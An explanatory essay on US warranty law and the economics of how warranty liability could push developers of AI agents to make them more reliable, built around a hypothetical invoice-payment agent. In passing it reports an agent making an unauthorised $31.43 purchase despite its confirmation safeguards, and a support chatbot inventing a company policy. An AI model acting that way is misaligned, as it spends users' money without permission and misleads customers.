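# Warranty law and the reliability of deployed AI systems

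## What is a warranty, and what must its giver pay when it is broken?

A warranty is a legally binding assurance about a product's qualities. A seller who tells a buyer that a pump moves 500 litres a minute has given a warranty, and if the pump moves only 300, the seller owes the buyer money. The buyer does not have to show that the seller was careless in building or testing the pump. A warranty can come from what the seller said or showed, but sales law also adds some warranties to a sale even if the seller never mentions them.

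In the United States, warranty rules come mainly from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on sales of goods that every state except Louisiana has enacted, with local variations. It covers express warranties, which are based on the seller's own statements, and two implied warranties, merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems also make assurances about them, and their customers have begun to trust those systems with money. Whether warranty liability could push these companies to make their systems more reliable depends on what a warranty covers and how much the seller must pay for breaking it.

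An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks through its own actions with little step-by-step approval. A developer builds an agent that pays supplier invoices and sells it for $30,000 to a furniture maker, the deployer. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching order and instructs the bank. It works for four months, then pays a stranger $80,000 that the deployer owes a timber supplier, although the deployer's records hold the supplier's correct account number. Nobody can get the money back, and the supplier still wants its $80,000. Lawyers disagree about whether software counts as "goods", and sellers can usually remove implied warranties with a disclaimer, a contract term such as "as is". We assume for now that Article 2 applies to the agent and that the developer disclaimed nothing.

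### The three warranties

A seller can create an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, by describing them, or by showing a sample or model. Section 2-313, printed in the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), requires the statement or sample to become "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller does not have to use a formal word such as "guarantee" or intend to give a warranty. Merely giving an opinion or praising the goods does not create one.

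Buyers do not have to prove that they relied on a seller's statement for it to count as part of the bargain. The official comments on UCC 2-313, written by the code's drafters, treat a seller's factual statements as part of the deal unless clear proof takes them out. The Hawaii State Legislature publishes these comments with notes on Hawaii cases. In one of those cases, a seller described a crane as having 30-inch treads but delivered it with 24-inch ones. The court held that the description was a warranty and that the seller had breached it. It also held that advertisements the buyer had never seen were not part of the bargain.

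Telling fact from praise is harder. In an example from a Lumen Learning business-law textbook, a salesperson called a used car "mechanically perfect", and the buyer had a warranty when it broke down. The claim that a bull calf would "put the buyer on the map" created no warranty, even though the calf turned out to be sterile. The textbook gives only a rough rule, which is that courts are more likely to enforce specific, measurable statements.

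For the misdirected payment, a court would start with what the developer told the deployer. "Outstanding accuracy" is praise, but "The agent pays only into accounts on your approved list" is a statement of fact, and one payment to any other account makes it false. A claim that the agent pays 99.9% of invoices correctly is also a statement of fact, but a single wrong payment proves very little because the claim allows for one error in a thousand. Section 2-607, in the New York State Senate's *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance* (2014), puts the burden of establishing a breach on a buyer who has accepted the goods, so the deployer would need records of many payments to prove that the 99.9% claim was false.

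The implied warranty of merchantability arises whenever the seller is a merchant who deals in goods of that kind, even if the seller makes no statement about them. Section 2-314, in the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014), lists six minimum qualities, and the important one here is that the goods are "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used". This standard is well short of perfection. According to the official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the code, the goods must be comparable to what is generally acceptable in that line of trade, and the price is an excellent guide to what the seller owes when the intended quality is in doubt.

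An invoice agent falls short of this standard if it misdirects payments more often than the trade accepts. Payment agents don't have the generations of trading history that settled what quality of grain is acceptable, so a court would probably have to build a standard from rival products, the price and perhaps the error rate of human clerks. The deployer must also show that the breach was the proximate cause of its loss, meaning a cause close enough to the loss to count legally. The developer can defend itself by proving that something after delivery caused the loss. For example, the claim would probably fail if an employee of the deployer had typed a wrong account number into the supplier list.

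A warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when, before the sale, the seller has reason to know the buyer's special purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment. The comments to section 2-315, again in the Hawaii State Legislature's edition, use shoes to illustrate how this differs from merchantability. People generally buy shoes for walking on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer wants a pair for climbing mountains. The buyer need not prove that the seller actually knew of the purpose, only that it had reason to. But the buyer must actually have relied on the seller, so the warranty does not protect a customer who insists on a particular brand.

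Suppose the furniture maker had explained that its suppliers often change banks and that many send handwritten invoices, and the developer had recommended the agent for that work. The developer might then have breached the fitness warranty even though the agent was merchantable because it handled typical invoices as well as its rivals did. If the furniture maker had instead tested five agents itself and picked this one, it would have trouble showing that it relied on the developer's judgment.

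### Warranty, negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, a deployer has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. It would need to find out how the developer trained and tested the agent, and then persuade a court that a careful developer would have done more. In a warranty claim, the court compares the agent with the assurance. The official comments allow evidence of the seller's care, but only to help show whether the goods fell short. One Hawaii case note reports that a seller was liable under the fitness warranty for a defect it had failed to detect.

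Buyers of computer systems cannot bring some negligence claims. In the District Court case *Hospital Computer Systems Inc v Staten Island Hosp*, a hospital accused its computer provider of breach of warranty, negligent design and repair, and professional malpractice. The judge held that New York courts would not recognise a claim for professional negligence against computer consultants. The judge left for trial the sales-law question of whether the hospital had validly revoked its acceptance of the software.

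Product liability, like warranty, can apply without carelessness. It belongs to tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, and an injured person can use it without having bought anything. Fortnow and Kim, in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, list three kinds of defect: a departure from the intended design, a flaw in the design itself, and inadequate warnings or instructions. For a design flaw, courts consider, among other things, whether a reasonable alternative design existed and what it would have cost, so these claims involve some of the inquiry into the maker's choices that a warranty claim avoids.

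The larger obstacle for the deployer is the economic loss rule, which usually leaves purely financial loss to contract law. The standard account of its reasons is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986). Turbines costing $1.4 million each had malfunctioned on four supertankers, and the companies chartering the ships sued the manufacturer for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income. They dropped their warranty claims after the manufacturer raised a time-limit defence, and went ahead in tort alone. The Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in negligence or strict liability to prevent a product from damaging itself.

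The Court reasoned in part that when a machine merely fails, its owner loses the benefit of a bargain that had already dealt with that risk. The manufacturer can restrict its liability, the purchaser pays less in exchange, and a business can insure against the rest. The Court also worried about where tort liability would end. If the charterers could recover, the companies that sub-chartered the ships might claim for the delays, and after them the charterers' customers.

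Some courts had disagreed. In a 1965 case about marred carpeting, New Jersey's highest court let a buyer sue the manufacturer in tort although the product had damaged nothing but itself. Courts that took this view thought it arbitrary to let buyers recover economic losses only when the product also hurt someone. They also believed that manufacturers could predict product failure and insure against it. The Supreme Court granted that these were legitimate questions but preferred the opposite rule, which California had adopted in a case about a defective truck and most states already followed. By then, New Jersey had abandoned the carpeting rule for commercial buyers.

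The deployer of the invoice agent probably could not recover the lost $80,000 in tort. *East River* does not quite settle the question, because it is a maritime case about products that damaged only themselves. The $80,000 was never part of the agent, so the deployer could argue that it is "other property", which tort law does protect. But *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that courts have rejected claims over software failures that caused financial harm, treating them as pure economic loss that belongs in contract law. In most states, the deployer would then have only its contract and the warranties in it.

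### What the seller owes

The basic measure of damages is a subtraction. Section 2-714, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Buyer's damages for breach in regard to accepted goods*, takes the value that the goods would have had if they had been as warranted and deducts the value of the goods as the buyer accepted them. Incidental and consequential losses come on top "in a proper case":

damages = (value as warranted − value as delivered) + incidental loss + consequential loss

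The price does not cap even the first term, as the Third Circuit's *Chatlos Systems, Inc. v. National Cash Register Corporation* (1982) showed. Chatlos had bought a business computer system for $46,020, and the system never did much of what the seller had warranted. Relying on expert testimony about the cost of a system that could perform all the promised functions, the trial judge valued the system as warranted at $207,826.50, subtracted the $6,000 that the delivered hardware was still worth, and awarded $201,826.50. The appeals court affirmed, though it said it might have reached a different figure. Judge Rosenn dissented, objecting that Chatlos had bargained for a cheap system and was collecting the value of a far superior one. The objection has some force, but if courts follow the majority, a seller's liability grows with what it promises, even when the price is low.

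Section 2-715 covers the losses that follow from the failure. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Buyer's Incidental and Consequential Damages* defines incidental loss as reasonable expenses connected with the breach, such as the cost of inspecting goods or arranging a substitute. Consequential loss includes any loss from needs the seller had reason to know about when it made the contract, if the buyer could not reasonably have prevented the loss. According to the official comments in the D.C. Council's edition, a buyer must generally tell the seller about particular needs but rarely about general ones, and the seller must pay for consequential loss even if it made every effort in good faith.

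Put numbers on the invoice agent. If it would have been worth its $30,000 price had it worked as promised, and is worth $18,000 as it stands, the difference in value is $12,000. Tracing the missing payment costs another $4,000, which is incidental loss. The $80,000 is consequential loss, and the developer of a payment agent can hardly deny having had reason to know that a misdirected payment costs the customer the payment. The total is $96,000, more than three times the price. Raji and colleagues describe warranty compensation as limited roughly to the value of the sale. That is a fair description of the difference in value in an ordinary case, but it is much too low for a product that handles other people's money, at least while the contract leaves consequential loss in place. (The contract in *Chatlos* had excluded it.)

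The developer's best reply would be that the deployer could reasonably have prevented the loss, since a buyer cannot recover such losses. Perhaps the deployer had switched off a second approval for large payments, or noticed the error within an hour and did not call the bank. Similarly, under the comments, a buyer who unreasonably skips an inspection that would have revealed the defect cannot blame the breach for injury to people or property. The deployer would answer that it bought the agent so that nobody had to check each payment. How much checking is reasonable for a product sold as needing little is a question of fact, and the deployer could lose on it.

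### Notice

A buyer who has accepted the goods can lose all of these remedies by staying silent. The notice rule in section 2-607, which Henning and Lawrence (2009) call "a nuclear bomb" in *A Unified Rationale*, requires the buyer to notify the seller within a reasonable time after the buyer discovers or should have discovered the breach, "or be barred from any remedy".

The message can be brief. According to the comments that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes, the buyer need only tell the seller that it claims a breach, without listing every objection or threatening a lawsuit. The comments also allow consumers more time than merchants. The time for giving notice can start before a deployer knows of the breach, because it runs from when the deployer "should have discovered" it. If the supplier complains in June about a payment from March, and the bank statement for March already showed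 the wrong account, the developer will argue that the time started in April. A separate time limit, normally four years, runs from delivery of the goods even if the defect is discovered later.

### People outside the contract

The deployer in the example bought directly from the developer. Lawyers call that direct contractual relationship privity, and a claimant traditionally needs it to sue on a warranty. *Two Too Many* (Camero, 2012) traces the requirement to an English case of 1842, in which the injured driver of a mail coach could not sue the coach's supplier because the supplier's contract was with the Postmaster General. American courts gradually dropped privity for tort claims but kept it much longer for warranties.

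Section 2-318 of the UCC relaxes the requirement. The states could not agree on how far to relax it, so the code has offered them three versions since 1966.

| Version | Who may sue besides the buyer | For what harm | States in 2012, by Camero's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative A | The buyer's family, household and house guests | Personal injury | 28 |
| Alternative B | Any natural person likely to use the goods or be affected by them | Personal injury | 6 |
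| Alternative C | Any person likely to use the goods or be affected by them, companies included | Personal injury, property damage and financial loss | 8 |

Of the other eight states, five have statutes that resemble Alternative C. Texas expressly leaves the matter to its courts, as Public.Law's *Chapter Neutral on Question of Third Party Beneficiaries of Warranties of Quality* shows.

The timber supplier has no contract with the developer, and without its $80,000 it has to take out an expensive loan. In New York, which has Alternative B, it has no claim under section 2-318, because the statute in Public.Law's *Third Party Beneficiaries of Warranties Express or Implied* (2014) protects only natural persons "injured in person". The Iowa Legislature's *Third party beneficiaries of warranties express or implied* (2012) extends to any person whom the seller could reasonably expect the goods to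 affect. A supplier waiting for payment from a payment agent plausibly fits that description.

These differences have decided cases. Camero describes an aerial photography business that bought a remanufactured aircraft engine through a distributor. A court applying South Dakota's Alternative C let the business sue the engine's maker for purely economic losses, including lost profits. In another case, eight fruit growers sued over boxes that could not hold the promised weight. Iowa law would have permitted their claim against the manufacturer, but the court applied Nebraska's Alternative A and dismissed it.

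The growers' case matters for any deployer that buys an agent through a reseller, because that deployer has no contract with the developer either. Camero writes that courts in almost every state now let a purchaser sue any seller in the distribution chain, but the Supreme Court in *East River* described privity as still generally enforced for purely economic claims between businesses. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a deployer with a purely financial loss should probably not rely on Camero's. Section 2-318 also gives outsiders no better warranty than the buyer received. According to the official comment in the D.C. Council's edition, any valid disclaimer or limit on remedies in the sales contract binds them too.

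Liability can still pass back to the developer through a series of contracts. Suppose the deployer were an accounting firm that used the agent to pay its clients' bills, and a client sued the firm over the lost $80,000. If the developer is answerable to the firm for that loss, section 2-607 lets the firm give the developer written notice of the lawsuit and invite it to come in and defend. If the developer does not defend and the firm later sues it, the developer cannot dispute any finding of fact from the client's lawsuit that is common to both cases.

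## When does warranty liability make a company invest in reliability?

A company that pays for its product's failures has a reason to prevent them. The developer of the invoice agent owed $96,000 for one misdirected payment, and a few more days of testing might have cost it less. But companies rarely pay the full cost of these failures, and their spending on reliability depends on the share they pay.

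### A model of the developer's choice

Suppose the developer's customers together put a million invoices a year through the agent, and that without further work the agent misdirects 1% of the payments. Most of these payments are much smaller than $80,000, and banks recover some of them, so let the average loss be $1,000. Customers then lose $10 million a year. The developer can reduce this by spending on testing, training data or checks on account numbers, and each $1 million it spends divides the failure rate by about 2.7. If it spends x, the failure rate is

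p(x) = 0.01 · exp(−x / $1 million)

The developer bears the whole cost of this work but pays only a share r of the losses. With N tasks and a loss of L per failure, it chooses x to minimise

x + r · N · p(x) · L

The survey *Warranties* (Wehrt, 1998) uses a similar model in which the manufacturer bears the full loss (r = 1).

The developer keeps spending as long as another dollar saves it more than a dollar in damages. The first dollar reduces losses by about $10, so it saves the developer 10r dollars, and each later dollar saves a little less. The developer therefore stops at x = $1 million × ln(10r), or spends nothing if r is 0.1 or lower.

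| Share of losses the developer pays (r) | Spending on reliability | Failure rate | Losses, including those the developer repays | Spending plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.3m | 0.1% | $1m | $3.3m |
| 0.5 | $1.6m | 0.2% | $2m | $3.6m |
| 0.2 | $0.69m | 0.5% | $5m | $5.7m |
| 0.1 or less | $0 | 1% | $10m | $10m |

Halving the developer's share from 1 to 0.5 raises the total cost by only $0.3 million, but lower shares do more harm. The developer pays $1 million in damages in each of the first three rows, so someone who saw only its bill for warranty claims could not tell whether its agent fails once in a thousand payments or five times as often.

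The sharp cut-off at 0.1 comes from the numbers chosen here. Wehrt assumes that the first small improvements in quality cost almost nothing, in which case any positive share induces some spending. The cut-off also falls as use grows. At ten million invoices a year it is 0.01, while at 100,000 even full liability induces no spending, and none would be worthwhile. A developer can spread the cost of one improvement over all its customers, so liability should have more effect on widely used systems than on niche ones.

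### Buyers who can and cannot see quality

The model leaves out the price. If customers knew the failure rate, they would pay less for an unreliable agent, and the discount would equal the losses they expected to bear. The developer would then bear a share r of the losses as damages and the rest as lost revenue, so it would spend $2.3 million on reliability whatever its warranty terms. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) covers a version of this argument by economists Polinsky and Shavell, in which prices reflect the harm buyers expect to suffer but not harm to third parties. For buyers' own losses, then, warranty liability improves reliability only to the extent that buyers misjudge the product.

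Buyers of AI agents probably misjudge them. A furniture maker that watches a demonstration learns very little about whether the agent fails 0.1% or 0.5% of the time, and it would have to check a thousand or more payments by hand to find out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, starts from this situation. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, all sellers get the same price, so a seller earns nothing extra for quality. Economists call this the lemons problem.

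A warranty is one way for a more reliable product to compete when customers can't judge reliability. Suppose one developer spends $20,000 per customer on its agent, and failures cost each customer $2,000 on average. A rival spends $15,000, but its agent's failures cost each customer $10,000 on average. Without warranties, customers who can't tell the two agents apart buy the rival's because it is cheaper. If both developers cover all losses, the first can break even at a price of $22,000, while the rival needs $25,000. Wehrt's general condition is that the better product wins under full warranties if the sum of its production cost and expected losses is lower. Customers don't need to know the failure rates, because the warranty covers their losses.

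Grossman argued that even a monopolist would have to offer such a warranty. He considered a seller of boxed apples who cannot lie about how many are in the box but can be vague. Buyers take a promise of at least six apples to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They presume that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. A seller often can't prove quality in advance, but everyone can see later whether the product broke down, so buyers can reason about warranties in the same way. Full cover costs little for a seller whose product rarely fails, so buyers take anything less as a sign of low quality and refuse to buy. The economist Michael Spence had reached a weaker conclusion in 1977 with a model of many competing sellers. In that model, better firms offer larger warranties, but buyers have to know from the market which warranties go with which quality.

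By Grossman's reasoning, a customer who is offered an agent "as is" should assume the worst about it. Businesses buy a lot of software on those terms without assuming the worst, so at least one of his assumptions must be wrong. One assumption is that the seller knows the product's quality. A developer may have good figures for typed invoices but not know how often its agent will misread one furniture maker's handwritten ones. If neither side knows the failure rate, a refusal to give a warranty may show only that the developer is unsure.

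Another assumption is that buyers draw correct inferences. Spence's 1977 paper also covered buyers who underestimate how often a product fails, and Wehrt explains the result. Suppose a customer will lose $3,000 a year to failures but expects to lose $1,000. A full warranty costs the developer $3,000, and the customer won't pay much more than $1,000 for it, so they agree on a partial warranty or none. In Wehrt's own example, buyers believe that products fail a third as often as they do, and they end up with the less reliable firm's product and no warranty. *Contractual structures and consumer misperceptions* (Michel, 2017) describes a worse case, in which naive consumers mistake a low-quality product with a poor warranty for a good one and overpay.

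Even if customers estimate the failure rate poorly, the developer has some incentive to invest, as long as their estimate rises and falls with the true rate. If customers always believe that the agent fails a third as often as it does, the price falls by a third of the losses that the developer leaves uncompensated. With r at 0.2, the developer's effective share is 0.2 + 0.8/3, or about 0.47, and it spends $1.5 million instead of the $0.69 million in the table. But if customers know only the average failure rate of all agents on the market, a single developer's improvements don't raise its price, and the figures in the table still apply.

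Liability that the seller can't disclaim would cover these cases, but it can also lead to too little output. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson compared liability rules when buyers underestimate their losses. In a competitive market, strict liability (which, like warranty, does not depend on carelessness) leads firms to the right level of safety and the right amount of output. If the sellers have market power, safety is still right but they sell too little. With enough market power, Polinsky and Rogerson prefer negligence, because firms can still have reason to take the right precautions while buyers bear the remaining losses. Only a few companies sell the most capable AI models, so strict liability could lead them to sell too little.

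### Why full cover can be too much

The furniture maker can also reduce losses by switching on a second approval for large payments, keeping its supplier list up to date and reading its bank statements. If the developer repaid every loss in full, the furniture maker would have little reason to do any of this.

*A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (Priest, 1981) proposes an "investment theory" of warranties, which Whitford summarises and criticises in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1982). The theory holds that a warranty assigns each loss to whichever party, manufacturer or customer, can avoid it more cheaply. Refrigerator warranties exclude dislodged shelves, for example, because the owner can put a shelf back more cheaply than the manufacturer can send someone. If neither party can avoid a loss, it goes to whichever can insure it more cheaply. Manufacturers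 are often poor insurers because they charge every customer the same price, although some customers have far more to lose.

The insurance argument is a respectable reason for excluding consequential loss. One deployer may use the invoice agent for $200 stationery bills and another for $2 million construction payments. If the developer covered both at a single price, the stationery buyer would be paying for the construction firm's insurance. An exclusion lets the construction firm buy its own cover or negotiate for it. But the exclusion also reduces r for every customer, which weakens the developer's incentive to prevent failures.

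Priest's division works well when each kind of failure has one obvious person to prevent it, but Wehrt points out that many do not. A car engine needs both correct adjustment by the manufacturer and sensible driving, and a breakdown becomes more likely if either is missing. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) models this situation. "Moral hazard" means that people take less care when someone else bears the loss, and it is double here because the seller and the buyer each decide separately how much care to take. This helps to explain why warranties give incomplete cover. *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) describes the best warranty as a balance between the seller's incentive to build well and the buyer's incentive to take care, and uses this balance to explain why cover usually shrinks over time and ends long before the product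 wears out. Under certain conditions, a warranty with two periods can produce the result that both sides would choose if each could see what the other was doing.

For the invoice agent, the best value of r may be somewhat below 1, depending on how much deployers can do to prevent losses. If a second approval catches most bad payments at a small cost, the developer should not pay for those the deployer approved without checking. Deployers can do less about an agent that works at night across thousands of accounts, so the argument for partial cover is weaker there. The sales-law rule on preventable losses is more precise than a flat percentage because, in principle, the developer owes everything for failures that a careful deployer would have missed and nothing for the others. However, a court has to tell the two apart, which is expensive.

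Whitford accepted that these considerations influence warranties but rejected Priest's stronger claim that they fully explain what warranties contain. If Priest is right, companies' own terms already assign losses to the right party, and courts that override a disclaimer can only make matters worse. But if other factors also shape warranties, a disclaimer may just be a term that buyers didn't notice, and overriding it might improve the product. This disagreement matters as much for AI contracts as it did for refrigerators. Few customers can know an agent's failure rate when they sign, so Whitford's position seems the safer starting point.

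### What reduces the developer's share

In practice, r can be far lower than buyers' incentives would justify. Suppose a fifth of the harm from bad payments falls on outsiders who cannot sue, customers claim for half of their own losses, and the contract lets them recover half of what they claim. The developer then pays 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the total, so r is 0.2. None of these fractions looks extreme, but together they cut spending on reliability from $2.3 million to $0.69 million.

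Contract terms are the simplest cause. If the contract had capped the developer's liability at the agent's $30,000 price, the furniture maker would have recovered less than a third of its $96,000. Arbitration clauses can also discourage customers from making claims.

Even without such terms, many people never claim. *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality When Some Consumers Do Not Seek Redress* (Golding, 1982) models a market in which half the buyers always claim for a broken product and half never do. A firm's choice of quality depends on the warranty payment multiplied by the share of its customers who claim. A $400 payment that one customer in ten claims gives the same incentive as a $100 payment that four in ten claim. A firm that sold only to people who never claim would let quality fall to nothing. Those people therefore buy the same products as the people who do claim. They never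 use the warranty, but they pay for it because it keeps quality up.

Golding then let firms choose how much trouble it is to claim. In this version, buyers claim only if the payment is worth more to them than the time claiming takes. Firms could reduce the trouble to some minimum at no cost, but they had no incentive to do so. If every firm made claiming as easy as possible, a newcomer could offer a bigger payment that was harder to get. That offer would attract the people who mind the trouble least, along with some who were never going to claim anyway.

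Golding's result is theoretical and includes no observed claim rates, but Priest's sample of real warranties contains a term that fits it. Two-thirds of the warranties made the customer pay to transport a defective product to the manufacturer's service centre, perhaps over a long distance. Priest thought this might suit customers who lived nearby and did not want to pay for other people's transport. Whitford suggested instead that the clause discourages claims, and that manufacturers can include it without losing sales because few buyers notice it.

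AI agents may cause many losses that are too small to be worth a claim. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report on policy for AI agents, gives an example from February 2025, when OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built in safeguards that should have made the agent ask before buying anything. Few people would sue over $31.43. If the same fault cost a million users that much each, they would lose over $31 million, and the company might repay almost none of it. Other losses go unclaimed because nobody finds them. A deployer cannot give notice of a breach if it never spots the duplicate payment, and people have fewer chances to spot errors when an agent works unsupervised.

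Harm to outsiders reduces r, and better-informed customers cannot fix this. The timber supplier that takes out a loan while it waits for its $80,000 has no say in which agent the furniture maker buys. Its losses do not lower the agent's price, and in most states they do not reduce the developer's profits through a warranty claim. If the deployer has to compensate the outsider, however, it has reason to pay more for a reliable agent or to pass the claim back to the developer.

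### Losses larger than the company

A company cannot pay out more than it has. This limit weakens its incentive to invest in reliability most when the possible losses are rare and very large. Wehrt similarly argues that a warranty is a believable signal because courts enforce it, except where the firm no longer exists by the time the defects appear.

Suppose a developer has $500 million in assets and its system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $50 million a year (0.5% of $10 billion), so it is well worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $500 million, so the safeguard saves it only $2.5 million a year, and it is better off not buying it. Even if the law made the developer liable for all the harm, r would in effect be 0.05, its assets divided by the harm. A developer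 with more than $4 billion in assets would buy the safeguard.

The developer also has no financial reason to make the catastrophe smaller. An emergency shutdown that cut the losses from $10 billion to $1 billion would save it nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. Higher damages don't help, because the developer already cannot pay. An insurer with large enough reserves could restore some of the incentive by charging less for safer systems. Warranty claims are unlikely to reach $10 billion anyway, since most victims of a disaster that large would have no contract with anyone in the chain of sale.

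The calculation leaves out what the owners hope to earn later. A company with $500 million in the bank may be worth several billion to its shareholders, who would lose all of that in a bankruptcy. A promising start-up might therefore take more care than we would expect from its bank balance alone. A developer already close to failing might take less care, because it has the least to lose and perhaps the most to gain from releasing a system early.

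### Reputation

Companies also make reliable products because they want customers to come back. Economists such as Klein and Leffler (1981) have studied this incentive in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. In the simple version that Golding describes, a firm loses the reputation it has built if it delivers lower quality than it promised. Profits from repeat customers have to cover the cost of building that reputation.

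In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding assistant, kept logging out customers who used more than one device. A support chatbot called Sam told them that the company allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and a bug had caused the logouts. Haykel reports that many customers cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor's chief executive apologised, gave refunds and promised to label replies written by AI. Reputation was about as strong an incentive for reliability as it can be, because the customers paid by subscription and could leave at once.

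In the model, reputation adds to r. If every bad payment costs the invoice developer $200 in future sales, the effect is the same as paying another fifth of the average loss. With r at 0.2, the developer behaves as if its share were 0.4. It spends $1.4 million on reliability, and losses fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. If it had disclaimed all liability, it would still spend $0.69 million because of reputation alone.

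A strong reputation could make warranty law unnecessary as an incentive for some products. It may also make companies more generous with warranties. Golding argues that a firm with a good name wants to make claims easy, because a compensated customer is less likely to conclude that the firm cheated. Golding's example is the department store Sears, whose name reassured buyers more than its warranty did. An unknown company offering the same or better terms would probably not have drawn Sears's customers away.

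But many losses that warranty claims miss don't damage a company's reputation either. Customers don't leave over a duplicate payment they never found, and the timber supplier couldn't leave because it was never a customer. Reputation also adds little incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway. It works better than warranty for small, visible failures like the eggs, where a customer can cancel in a minute and a legal claim would take months. Warranty works better when a customer is locked into one supplier, or when a loss is large and private enough that other customers never hear of it.

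### What the evidence shows

Priest tested the theories on 62 consumer product warranties issued in 1974. If manufacturers use their bargaining power to avoid obligations, those with more market power should offer less coverage, but Priest did not find this. If warranties are signals, the terms that buyers notice should be very similar within an industry. This was partly true, but products with longer lives did not come with longer warranties. Priest concluded that the investment theory explained the variation best. Whitford replied that Priest knew no more than an intelligent layperson about the products' technology or the insurance available to customers, and had mostly shown that plausible explanations exist. Priest's study examined the terms of warranties and did not test whether stronger warranties led manufacturers to build better products.

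Other researchers compared warranty terms with the reliability ratings in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Wiener (1985) and Kelley (1988) found that more reliable products had better warranties in several classes of consumer goods. Bryant and Gerner (1978, 1981) did not find that warranties were accurate signals. Even the positive results are weak evidence about incentives. As Golding notes, a reliable product is cheaper to guarantee. A manufacturer that made its product reliable for reasons other than warranty liability would therefore also tend to offer a better warranty.

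Business buyers are closer to the deployers of AI agents. Chu and Chintagunta (2009), in *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties in the U.S. Server Market*, used a statistical model of demand for computer servers to estimate the effects of different warranties. They divided the value of a server warranty into insurance and price discrimination, which means charging different customers different amounts. They describe these as the two main reasons for offering warranties in that market. In a 2011 study of servers and cars, they again found evidence for insurance, and for the use of warranty menus to sort customers. Neither finding rules out an effect on quality, but they suggest that companies can have good commercial reasons, unrelated to improving the product, for selling warranties.

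The best evidence that payment terms affect reliability comes from aircraft engines. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) compares engines that a major manufacturer maintained under two kinds of contract. Under one, customers paid for maintenance time and materials, so the manufacturer could earn money when an engine needed work. Under the other, its pay depended on performance. Customers with different engines or habits may prefer different contracts, so the paper uses a two-stage model to allow for this. Engines were significantly more reliable under the performance-based contracts. This supports the model's basic mechanism in a setting where both sides are experts and can measure how an engine performs. The contracts covered maintenance after the sale, so the result may owe more to better upkeep than to better design.

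None of these studies isolates the effect of warranty law on quality, because manufacturers and customers chose the terms themselves and the legal rules stayed the same. A better test would follow similar products through a change in the law, such as a state's decision to let businesses outside the contract sue for financial loss, and compare their failure rates with those in states that kept the old rule. Even that test could miss the effect, because a manufacturer that sells nationwide is unlikely to build a more reliable version of its product for a single state.

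## Why has software mostly escaped warranty liability?

So far we have assumed that Article 2 covers the invoice agent and that its developer disclaimed nothing. Few software buyers can rely on both assumptions. A court may decide that the software doesn't count as goods. If it does, the seller's contract usually disclaims the implied warranties and limits the damages, and courts often enforce those terms even against a buyer who never saw them.

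### Is software "goods"?

Article 2 applies to transactions in goods, which it defines as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. Furniture and toasters clearly qualify. Software is harder to classify because the customer gets a copy of a program, often with installation, training and support, and the seller usually keeps ownership of the program and grants only a licence to use it.

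A leading decision that software is goods, the Third Circuit's *Advent Systems Ltd. v. Unisys Corp.* (1991), concerned a broken distribution deal, not defective software. Advent had agreed to supply a system that turned engineering drawings into a computer database, and Unisys was to sell it in the United States. Unisys pulled out after about six months, and a jury awarded Advent $4.55 million for breach of contract. Unisys then argued that the deal was a sale of goods and therefore unenforceable, because Article 2 generally requires a written quantity and the contract had none. The trial judge had thought that the services in the deal, such as training and marketing staff, outweighed the products.

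The appeals court agreed with Unisys on this point and ordered a new trial, although it also held that the contract satisfied the writing rule. It distinguished the intellectual work of creating a program from the copy on a disk, which is a movable thing. Similarly, a compact disc of an orchestra's performance is goods even though the performance itself is not.

Most courts apply Article 2 to a mixed contract if the transaction was mainly for goods rather than services. Elvy (2023), in *Commercial Law as a Source of Privacy and Cybersecurity Protection*, lists the factors courts consider under this predominant-purpose test: the wording of the contract, the parties' reasons for making it, the cost of the goods relative to the services, and the seller's line of business. No single factor is decisive. In *Camara v. Hill*, a dispute over a computer system, the court noted that all the seller's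 quoted prices related to goods. LexBlog reports that another court, applying Delaware law, treated the downloaded program PC TuneUp as goods, rejecting the argument by AVG, the security software company that sold it, that it was a service.

It is hard to predict whether a court will treat software as goods. *Installation Failure* (Gottlieb, 2015) finds no national consensus, partly because "software" covers everything from a phone game to a custom billing system. Some decisions that favour buyers are also weaker than they look. In the Third Circuit's *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991), for example, all three companies agreed that the program was goods, so the court never had to decide.

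Sellers can also argue that they haven't sold anything, because a sale under Article 2 passes title to the buyer and a licence to use a program does not. Brennan, a lawyer who ran a software firm, argued both that a program is not a good and that a licence is not a sale. Courts have often applied Article 2 to licensed software anyway. Software companies adopted licences mainly to stop shops from renting out their programs, rather than to escape warranties. A footnote in *Step-Saver* explains that copyright law let anyone who bought a copy of a program rent it out, and the shops' customers could then duplicate it at home. Companies hoped to keep control of the copy by calling the transaction a licence.

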